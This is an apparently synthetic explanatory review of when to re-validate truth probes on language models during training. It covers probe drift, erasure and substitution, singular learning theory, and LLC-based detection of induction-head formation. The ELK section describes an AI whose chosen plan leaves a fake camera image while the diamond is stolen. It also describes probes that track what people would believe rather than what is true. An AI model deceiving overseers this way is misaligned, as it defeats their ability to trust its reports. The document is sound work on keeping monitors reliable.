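# Detecting internal reorganization during training as a trigger for re-validating truth probes

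## Truth probes, re-validation and abrupt changes in training

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a neural network and estimates whether the network represents a given statement as true. Researchers fit a probe on one saved version of a network, using statements whose truth they already know, and then check it on more statements of the same kind. If training continues, the network changes but the probe does not, so researchers eventually have to check the probe again (re-validation). It is hard to know when to do this. One proposal is to watch for abrupt changes inside the network during training and re-validate the probe when one occurs.

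### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that work through the text in a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own list of numbers, its activations, and a large model has thousands of them per token. Each layer adds something to the list it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write this as a running sum, which in simplified notation is

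h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector of activations after layer ℓ. The term a_ℓ comes from the layer's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and m_ℓ comes from a block that processes each token separately.

Training adjusts the network's weights, and activations are what those weights compute for a particular input. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The same sentence produces different vectors at two checkpoints, and although the vectors have the same number of dimensions, a given direction is not guaranteed to mean the same thing in both. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation on the running sum singles out particular axes, so a network can store a distinction along any direction. The architecture does not keep that direction fixed as training continues.

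### How a truth probe works

Fitting a probe requires labelled statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built most of their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and kept them simple enough that the model had very likely learned the facts. They ran each statement through models of the LLaMA-2 family and recorded the activations at the closing punctuation mark. They chose this position because swapping activations there between a true and a false statement changed whether the model output "TRUE" or "FALSE".

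The probe turns a vector of activations h into a score:

score = w·h + b

The vector w holds one number per activation. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its matching number in w. Adding b shifts every score by the same amount, and a positive score counts as "true". *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used a similar probe, which passes w·h through a sigmoid to get a number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid doesn't change the ranking of the statements.

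Two common ways to choose w are logistic regression and the difference of means. Logistic regression adjusts w until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The difference of means, a simpler method, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the simpler method classified about as well, and that its direction had more causal effect on the model's output. Logistic regression can miss the truth direction when another feature varies in the data and its direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction, because it tilts w to reduce interference from that feature.

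The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.5 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, one that does no better than chance has 0.5, and one that scores every false statement above every true one has 0. The shift b cancels out of every comparison, so AUC does not measure whether the cut-off between "true" and "false" is in the right place.

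A high AUC shows that some feature along w separates the two groups, but that feature may not be truth. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between a city statement's truth and the probability the model assigned to its text. When the statements were negated with "not", the correlation became −0.63. A probe that detected probable text rather than truth would do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. Speaking of "the" truth direction is also a simplification, because *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that a second probe, constrained to be orthogonal to the first, still beat chance.

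### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

People most want truth probes for statements they cannot label themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the lens. To predict that video correctly, the network would presumably have to represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is to build a faithful reporter, a device that reads the network's internal state and outputs what the network represents as true, even where nobody could check the answer from the video. Truth probes are the simplest reporters and share the basic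 difficulty. The training labels come only from cases that people can judge, and a reporter that had learned to output what people would believe could fit those labels as well as a faithful one.

### Drift, erasure and substitution

A frozen probe is fitted on one version of a model and applied unchanged to a later version. It is stale if it has lost accuracy because the model changed. A toy network with two activations can show how a probe that once passed its check can go wrong. The probe uses only the first activation, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0.

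| State of the network | True statements | False statements | AUC of frozen probe | AUC of newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the probe was fitted | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After drift | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| After erasure | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After substitution | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

Drift means that the network still encodes the distinction, but in a direction or position where the frozen probe no longer classifies statements correctly. The table shows a quarter turn, but a shift without rotation is also drift. If both groups move by (3, 0), their scores become 4 and 2, so the AUC is still perfect even though the probe classifies every statement as true. Counting wrong answers at the cut-off during re-validation will catch this error, which AUC alone will miss.

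Erasure means that the model no longer represents the distinction. For example, fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of data) to write invented history might leave it with no internal way to separate real events from made-up ones. A new probe then fails along with the old one. However, a failed new probe is not conclusive evidence of erasure because, as Barez and colleagues caution, low accuracy can also mean that the probe was too simple for the form in which the network holds the information. The distinction might also survive at another layer.

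Substitution is the most troublesome case, because the frozen probe still scores well on labelled statements but now tracks something other than truth. Suppose that in the toy network the first activation has come to track what people would believe, while the second tracks what is true. The two agree on labelled statements. They disagree on the claim that the diamond is in the vault when the thief has it and the camera shows a fake. The activations are then (1, −1), and the frozen probe classifies the claim as true. A new difference-of-means probe, fitted on the same labels, weights both activations equally, so its score is exactly zero. Both probes have a perfect AUC on all the statements that people can label.

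Fitting a new probe therefore distinguishes drift from erasure but does not detect substitution. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, made this comparison with linear probes for properties other than truth, such as harmful requests and private data, after changes to the underlying models.

### Induction heads and grokking

A language model's training loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, mostly falls smoothly. Particular abilities and internal structures can still appear within a short stretch of training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) lists the names in use for such events: breakthroughs, emergence, breaks and phase transitions. "Phase transition" comes from physics and suggests more theory than most of the observations can carry. The plainer word "transition" will do for any change in a model's structure or behaviour that is fast compared with the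 training around it. (Singular learning theory offers a stricter notion and a number to go with it, the local learning coefficient or LLC, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around a set of weights.)

The best-known case in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it, which lets the induction head find where the current token occurred before, attend to the token that followed, and copy it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that these heads formed abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better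 at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve showed a small bump. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, the models got better at completing "the Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far been followed by "Dursley".

The training objective seems to affect how abruptly such structure forms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without any loss on the tokens an induction head could predict. These models did not show the usual transition, but some heads still showed a weaker form of the matching pattern. A detector tuned to sudden changes could miss the same kind of structure when it forms gradually.

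Grokking is seemingly sudden generalization long after a network has memorized its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps round at 97 as a clock does at 12. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, there was very little sign of generalization before 100,000 steps, and near-perfect accuracy took close to 1,000,000. The rise looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis, but it may take up most of the run when counted in steps.

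A network's internals can also change before its behaviour does. Barez and colleagues, drawing on later work that analysed the internals of grokking networks, describe a general solution that builds up while the network still relies on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps only once the general solution dominates, so an alarm based on accuracy would go off late.

### The proposal and the two links it needs

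The closest published statement of the idea is in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a research agenda for studying how structure forms in networks during training. It suggests that evaluation pipelines could use structural changes, and their locations in the weights, to determine "when and where to look". In a comment on the agenda, John Wentworth put the safety case more strongly, arguing that an observer can extrapolate from earlier training between transitions, but that extrapolation fails at a transition. For truth probes, the trigger would be a signal measured during training, and the probe would be re-validated when that signal crosses a threshold.

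Duan recommends re-validating by default after any fine-tuning, which is simpler than using a trigger because it needs no detector. A trigger would be useful mainly during a long training run, where there is no obvious event after which to re-validate.

The trigger works only if detectors find the reorganizations that matter. The loss curve is poorly suited to this because, as Barez and colleagues note, most transitions are too small to show up in it. They also note that some apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. A score that gives credit only for exactly right answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. They add that this does not explain every case, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that transitions might instead occur almost constantly in some part of the weights,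 with no good way to sort them. A trigger that fired all the time would amount to re-validating on a schedule, with more computation.

The approach also assumes that reorganizations are when probes fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an argument for this. It discusses training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that each reporter needs only a small update. This hope can fail if a predictor acquires a second way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, one method might compute every cell and another might track gliders, patterns that move across the grid as units. A reporter that can translate only the cell-based method would need a whole new part to translate gliders, and a frozen probe would never get one. However, the new method can start with a tiny weight and grow, so the predictor changes smoothly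 throughout, which makes the reorganization harder to detect.

There are also reasons to doubt that failures cluster at transitions. Barez and colleagues report that the directions of learned features keep drifting for a while after their meanings have settled, and slow drift can degrade a frozen probe without any reorganization. A transition may also have nothing to do with truth. Induction heads, for example, copy patterns, and in large models they form perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training, when few people would have a truth probe to protect. The formation of the truth direction itself would be more relevant. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) observed this in a toy model as a separate phase after memorization. Studies so far have examined either the detection of transitions or the failure of probes, and nobody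 seems to have run a transition detector alongside a frozen truth probe and counted how often the alarm came in time.

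## What singular learning theory predicts, and why a transition need not break a probe

Without an experiment that pairs a transition detector with a truth probe, the case for the trigger relies on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. The theory describes how learning can switch from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate, and some detectors estimate a quantity from it, the LLC. But the theory's quantities depend only on how the loss varies with the weights, whereas a probe depends on activations.

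### The local learning coefficient

Different weights can make a network compute the same function. For example, if a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. The minimum of the loss is therefore usually a curve or surface of equally good weights rather than a single point. The LLC measures how much the weights around a given solution can vary without raising the loss much.

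Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a volume. Take weights θ* at a local minimum of the loss, and a small ball around them. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at θ*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby weights do almost as well.

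An example with two weights, u and v, shows the difference. If the loss is u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is half the number of weights, as for any ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. If the loss is u²v⁴, the area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing the tolerance ε by 16 divides the first area by 16 but the second only by 2. The logarithm appears when equally degenerate surfaces cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example u²v², whose low-loss region surrounds two crossing lines and has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

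Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises, on average, when noise moves the weights around near θ*:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at θ*)

where n is the number of training examples. They sample the nearby weights by running gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards θ*. In deep linear networks, where exact values are available for comparison, the estimates were accurate for up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks there are no exact values to check against, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing one network or checkpoint with another.

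### The free energy formula and the critical sample size

Bayesian learning does not select one set of weights. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over all possible weights, and multiplies the prior density at each θ by exp(−n L_n(θ)), where L_n is the average loss on n data points. Rescaled so that it sums to one, the result is the posterior. The free energy F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the largest share of the posterior. Watanabe's formula gives its size for large n:

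F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

L is the loss at the best weights in the region, λ and m are the values at the most degenerate of those weights, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. All logarithms are natural.

The middle terms come from the volume law. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because their exponential factor is close to zero. The rest contribute roughly the volume at ε = 1/n, which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

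The proof requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights (it equals a power series near every point) and requires a bound on how much the loss varies between examples. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the second condition is for real data.

Now compare two regions. Region B has a lower loss than region A but a higher λ, so it fits the data better and takes up less room. Ignoring terms smaller than log n,

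F_A − F_B = n(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A) log n

When n is small, the logarithmic term is larger and A holds more of the posterior. But n grows faster than log n, so B eventually overtakes. The critical sample size is where the two sides balance:

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

Suppose the losses differ by 0.001 and the LLCs by 5. Then n / log n must equal 5,000, which gives n near 54,500 (log 54,500 is about 10.9, and 5,000 × 10.9 = 54,500). The switch is quick, even though nothing unusual happens in the data during it. At 50,000 data points A outweighs B by about 60 to 1, and at 60,000 B outweighs A by nearly 150 to 1.

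### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden activations and then reconstructs the six. Each input has an arrow in the plane of the two activations, and in the better solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half.

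The formula puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and found the switch between 600 and 700. To get this agreement, they had to include a constant term from the prior, without which the critical size is about 445. The same constant would matter less in the larger example above, moving 54,500 by only about 3,000.

Gradient training keeps the data set fixed while the number of update steps grows, so the formula does not give the step at which a transition happens. Chen and colleagues call a switch during training a dynamical transition, to distinguish it from a Bayesian one. They trained the same toy network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known polygons and their variants, and whenever it dropped to the next plateau, the estimated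 LLC jumped.

So the same solutions mattered in the posterior and under SGD, and both processes moved towards lower loss and higher λ. But Chen and colleagues did not observe the posterior's most distinctive transition, from pentagon to hexagon, under SGD, even though the training runs used 1,000 data points, well past the critical number. They explain that two regions can be far apart or have a high loss barrier between them, which would stop SGD from moving from one to the other even when the posterior favours the second.

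They conjecture, conversely, that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. They started one set of runs close to a four-cornered arrangement to make transitions easier to see, so the experiment is not good evidence of how often transitions happen in runs with an ordinary start. The pattern extends beyond this network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) links transitions in agents trained by reinforcement learning to rapid falls in regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) and rapid rises in the estimated LLC.

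Levine lists the bridge from Bayesian learning to gradient descent as an open problem, and part of the difficulty is the definition of the LLC. Plateaus can sit near saddles, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The set of weights with loss no more than ε above the saddle's then includes everything downhill, so its volume does not shrink to zero as ε does, and λ is undefined there. The estimator still returns a number at a saddle, but there is no theorem about what that number means. A jump in it may still be a useful trigger, but experiments have to establish how reliable it is.

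The LLC can also fall. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction, in the limit where the weights stay on the zero-loss set. In the earlier example u²v⁴, the loss is zero on both lines, u = 0 and v = 0. Away from the crossing, λ is 1/2 on the first line and 1/4 on the second. In Larsson's heuristic calculation for losses of this form, the weights drift along the first line to the crossing, move onto the second and stay there. The general results identify a candidate for this motion without proving full convergence to it, and they do not cover the uneven noise of ordinary SGD. Still, they suggest a kind of change that neither the loss curve nor an alarm set only for rises in the LLC would detect.

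### Rotating the activations at constant loss

A probe can also fail without any transition, as Chen's toy network shows. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes neither the output nor the loss, so Chen and colleagues treat every rotated pentagon as the same solution, but the rotation does affect a probe. Suppose a probe is fitted to detect the first input by reading along its arrow, and the pentagon then rotates by 72 degrees. The pentagon looks the same, but a neighbouring input's arrow now points where the first one did, so the frozen probe detects the neighbour instead.

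The general argument below uses published ideas but does not itself come from published work. Suppose a two-layer linear network has activations h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any rotation Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The new output is W₂QᵀQW₁x = W₂W₁x for every input x, so the loss is the same on any data. The activations are now Qh, and the truth direction has rotated with them.

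The LLC has not changed either. The replacement maps the weights around the old solution onto the weights around the new one, preserving their losses and volumes, so V(ε) is the same at every ε, and so are λ and m. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the loss leaves the LLC unchanged. A detector that monitored only the loss and the LLC would therefore miss the replacement.

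How much does the probe suffer? Suppose the activations of true and false statements scatter around two centres that are 3 units apart, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The frozen probe reads along the line that originally joined the centres. After a rotation that turns this line by θ, the gap between the centres along the probe is 3 cos θ, and the noise along it is still 1. The difference between a random true score and a random false score has mean 3 cos θ and standard deviation √2, so

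AUC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Rotation | Gap along the frozen probe | AUC of frozen probe | AUC of newly fitted probe | Change in loss and LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | none |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.98 | none |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 | none |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | none |
| 180° | −3.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | none |

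This is pure drift, since a newly fitted probe works as well as ever. The old probe's AUC barely changes over the first 30 degrees of rotation, so a re-validation could pass a probe that is already a third of the way to being useless. Signals computed from the loss miss the rotation, but comparing the activations of the same statements at the two checkpoints would reveal it without labels.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, provide the closest evidence. They moved the weights of a two-layer linear network at random among solutions with identical output, and a linear decoder frozen at the start rapidly lost accuracy. Hidden activations in such networks can vary so widely that one choice of weights made them trace the outline of an elephant while still solving the task perfectly. Requiring the network to be robust to noise in its weights removed most of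 this variation, but the hidden activations could still be rotated.

### What restricts the rotation, and what could drive it

All the layers of a transformer share one running sum of activations, so rotating that sum leaves the model's output unchanged only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry and notes that it is exact under this condition.

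Normalization layers can limit this rotational symmetry. RMSNorm, which many current language models use, rescales the activation vector by its length. Rotation does not change length, so this step preserves the symmetry, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. But RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so the result depends on the choice of axes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are left in place and differ from one another, the only remaining symmetries of this kind are reorderings of the coordinates and flips of their signs. Absorbing the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices restores the full rotational symmetry. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one more direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*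 (2026) describes how to move that subtraction into adjacent matrices too.

A gradual rotation is still possible with the gains, because a matrix that reads from the running sum can compensate by undoing the gains, undoing the rotation and applying the gains again. But this stretches the matrix as well as rotating it, so weight decay, which penalizes large weights, no longer penalizes every rotated version equally. A real transformer is therefore less free to rotate than the linear network.

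Even the smaller set of symmetries can break components that researchers attach to activations. Sweeney reordered and sign-flipped the coordinates of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with matching changes to its weights, and tested an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights) for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The adapter's accuracy fell from 0.945 on the original model to 0.622 on the altered one, which scored 0.525 without an adapter. Applying the same reordering and flips to the adapter restored accuracy to 0.944. A probe direction must be reordered and flipped in the same way to keep working. However, Sweeney imposed this change by hand, and ordinary training would be unlikely to make it so abruptly.

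A symmetry makes the movement possible but doesn't cause it, because the loss is constant along the symmetry and the gradient therefore has no component in that direction. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, show that the randomness of SGD is enough to cause it. They trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce its input, one example at a time, with a small penalty on large weights. Individual examples repeatedly push the weights slightly off the minimum-loss surface, where the next update has a small component parallel to the surface. That component would be zero on the surface itself. These components add up to a random walk that rotates the hidden activations while performance stays stable. A random walk typically needs four times as long to go twice as far, so the probe's accuracy would decline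 gradually, with no event for a detector to catch.

The optimizer can also contribute. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, scales the update to each weight separately, so its steps can have a component along the symmetry even when the gradient has none.

Only measurement can show whether any of this is large in practice, and Duan and others have measured how real probes hold up. Sweeney matched coordinates between base models and versions with further training, and found that 96 to 100 per cent kept their places. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because a rotation in a single plane is enough to turn the truth direction by 90 degrees. In a space of about 1,500 dimensions, that rotation would barely change most individual coordinates if the directions involved were spread across many of them. Nearly every coordinate could still match itself while the probe's AUC fell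 to 0.50.

### New structure that leaves the probe intact

The opposite mismatch, a transition that leaves the probe intact, does not require a symmetry. Suppose the weights fall into two groups that affect separate parts of the loss, and the probe reads activations that depend only on the first group. The network's LLC is then the sum of the two groups' LLCs. If a new circuit forms in the second group, lowering the loss by 0.001 and raising λ by 5 as in the worked example, the network has gone through a real transition. This sets off the alarm, but re-validation finds nothing wrong because every probe score is exactly what it was before.

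Real circuits share the running sum of activations, so the separation is rarely this clean. A new circuit changes the probe's scores only through what it adds along the probe's direction. A constant addition shifts every score equally, so it only misplaces the cut-off. An addition that varies between statements for reasons unrelated to truth acts as extra noise. If it is as large as the existing noise, the AUC in the example falls from 0.98 to 0.93, which is a real loss but much smaller than the loss from a 60-degree rotation that the LLC would not register. Induction heads, whose formation shows up in LLC estimates on small transformers, copy patterns from true and false text alike, so the jump they cause gives little reason to expect a larger loss.

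## Experiments that find induction-head formation from the loss landscape

Induction heads are a good test for a transition detector because researchers can tell independently of the detector when they form. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used two scores to date their formation. The in-context learning score is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, so it becomes more negative as the model gets better at using earlier text. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly an attention head at the second occurrence of a token in a sequence attends back to the first.

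Both scores require knowing what an induction head does, but a re-validation trigger would have to react to changes that nobody has described yet. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the LLC, which doesn't require this knowledge, changes at the same time. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, because earlier work had studied induction heads in that architecture. They also trained a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each input lists pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model must predict y for the next x.

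### From LLC estimates to stages

The noisy gradient descent that supplies the LLC estimator with nearby weights is called Langevin sampling. If u is the displacement from the checkpoint, each step of the sampler computes

new u = u − (η/2)(nβ g + γu) + √η ξ

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, ξ is random normal noise, η is the step size and γ sets the strength of the pull back to the checkpoint. The adjustable factor nβ replaces n / log n in the estimator, so the estimated LLC is nβ times the average rise in loss.

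For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They set nβ to 100/log 100, or about 21.7, so an average rise in loss of 0.1 adds about 2.2 to the estimate. They used the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother.

They then fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, to the estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A stage boundary is a point where this slope is zero. A point where the slope is only close to zero also counts if the slope's size has a local minimum there and is below a chosen tolerance. The idea comes from the toy network of Chen and colleagues, where plateaus separated successive solutions. A boundary therefore marks a pause between changes that happen within the stages.

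### The five stages of the language model

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and in-context learning improved |
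| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change identified |

The early boundary at step 900 agrees well with the independent measurements. The model's predictions came closest to simple two-token statistics near that step, within 0.3 nats (the unit of loss) of the best possible score on that measure. Removing the model's information about token positions had almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards.

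Induction heads formed over two stages, LM3 and LM4. The previous-token heads they rely on strengthened during both stages, and the induction heads themselves appeared in LM4. In principle, the boundary at step 6,500 gives about 2,000 steps of lead time before LM4 begins. An earlier sign appeared during LM2, when the later heads of the circuit were already starting to read from the directions that the earlier heads wrote to, before the circuit was visible in the attention patterns or outputs.

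Two parts of the curve have no clear explanation. The LLC estimate fell during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues could only suggest an interaction between heads as the cause. They also found nothing to match LM5. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, which is good evidence that the early boundaries are not sampling noise. LM5 was less consistent and contained further stages in three of the runs.

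Boundaries are pauses, so a rule that tests the probe at every boundary would test it before and after the induction heads form, at steps 8,500 and 17,000, but not while they form. If their formation broke the probe soon after the first test, researchers could rely on a stale probe for most of the 8,500 steps between tests. A trigger based on a steep slope would react during the change, but it would need its own threshold.

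### The regression model and the comparison with curvature

The regression model also went through five stages, nearly identical across five seeds. It first learned to ignore the earlier pairs and predict the average, which is zero. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the pairs. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while the estimated LLC fell. Many weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero, so its output came to depend on a few dimensions of the running sum. Hoogland and colleagues again found no significant change in the last stage.

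The loss curve clearly showed the first two of this model's four boundaries, and the LLC revealed the other two, at steps 126,000 and 320,000. The later two are more interesting for probing because the collapse changed how the model used its activations while ordinary performance kept improving.

A detector that needs less compute might use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature in each direction. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues in the regression model and found only one of the four boundaries with them. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. The most sharply curved directions dominate these Hessian statistics, whereas the LLC also depends on the many nearly flat ones. They made this comparison only on the regression model, so it does not establish that curvature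 would miss induction heads.

### Locating the change in a single head

A boundary in the whole-model curve shows when a change happened but not where in the model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) computed a separate LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of two-layer model. For this refined LLC, the sampler varies one head's weights and holds all other weights at their trained values.

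The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions, such as attending to the previous token, performing induction, or predicting memorized sequences. Wang and colleagues had identified these functions separately, from attention patterns and the effect of switching heads off.

They also computed the loss on computer code instead of ordinary text. The two induction heads ended with almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Switching off the heads confirmed the difference by showing that this head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

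Knowing which layer changed would help users decide whether to re-validate a truth probe, because each layer of a transformer can affect only later layers. If the probe reads activations after the first layer, a change confined to a second-layer induction head cannot affect its scores, so its users could ignore that alarm. They would have to re-validate the probe after an alarm from the previous-token heads in the first layer. Using factual statements instead of code might further limit alarms to heads whose weights matter for predicting facts.

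Refinement increases the risk of false alarms, because any of 16 curves can produce one. If each curve had an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a spurious boundary in some period, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 per cent. Refinement also doesn't help detect exact rotations of the running sum, because they leave the single-head LLCs unchanged too.

### Running the method as an alarm

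Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide finished training runs into stages, which is easier than flagging a change during training. Their smoothed curve uses estimates on both sides of each point, so the boundary at step 6,500 depends partly on later checkpoints. A monitor running during training would have to wait until the curve had visibly turned.

The length of the wait depends on how noisy the estimates are. In the regression model, repeated estimates with different sampler seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The difference between two independent estimates then has a standard deviation of 4.2 × √2, or about 5.9, so a fall between two checkpoints has to reach about 12 to equal two standard deviations. Averaging over more checkpoints lowers that threshold but delays detection, while running more chains lowers it but takes more computation.

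Hoogland and colleagues state that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the slope is measured per step or per unit of log time. Using log time does not change where the slope is exactly zero, but it affects near-plateaus. A slope of 0.001 per step equals 1 per unit of log time at step 1,000 and 10 at step 10,000, so in log time the same drift per step could count as a plateau early in training and exceed the tolerance later. The procedure runs automatically once someone has fixed these choices, but a fair test would fix them on one run and apply them unchanged to another.

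The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. If the gradient term is too strong, they diverge. If the steps are too small, they do not settle before the chain ends, and if the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the chain can move to a better solution nearby. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for nβ, where a high value keeps the samples local and reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, and a value that is too low risks crossing into another basin. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings which work at the end of training may fail earlier. This is awkward for an alarm because its users must choose the settings before the later checkpoints exist.

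Better samplers may ease some of these problems. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs are known, and found that the ones that adapt the step size to each weight gave better estimates.

The rate of false alarms is harder to establish, because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes to match them, without fixing a list of real changes in advance. Possible false alarms include the extra boundaries late in three of the five language-model runs, where they describe the estimates as noisy. Another is in a one-layer language model, which learned two-token statistics by step 900, as the two-layer model did, but whose LLC curve had an additional boundary at about step 400, followed by a fall that they did not investigate. Any of these might instead be a real change that their measurements missed. A truth probe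 would offer a clearer criterion, since an alarm's usefulness would depend on whether the probe had lost accuracy.

### Larger models and the cost of the estimates

Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the two-layer language model took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU. The additional runs used fewer chains and took only about 2 TPU-hours each, so a rough alarm would need less compute than the original run.

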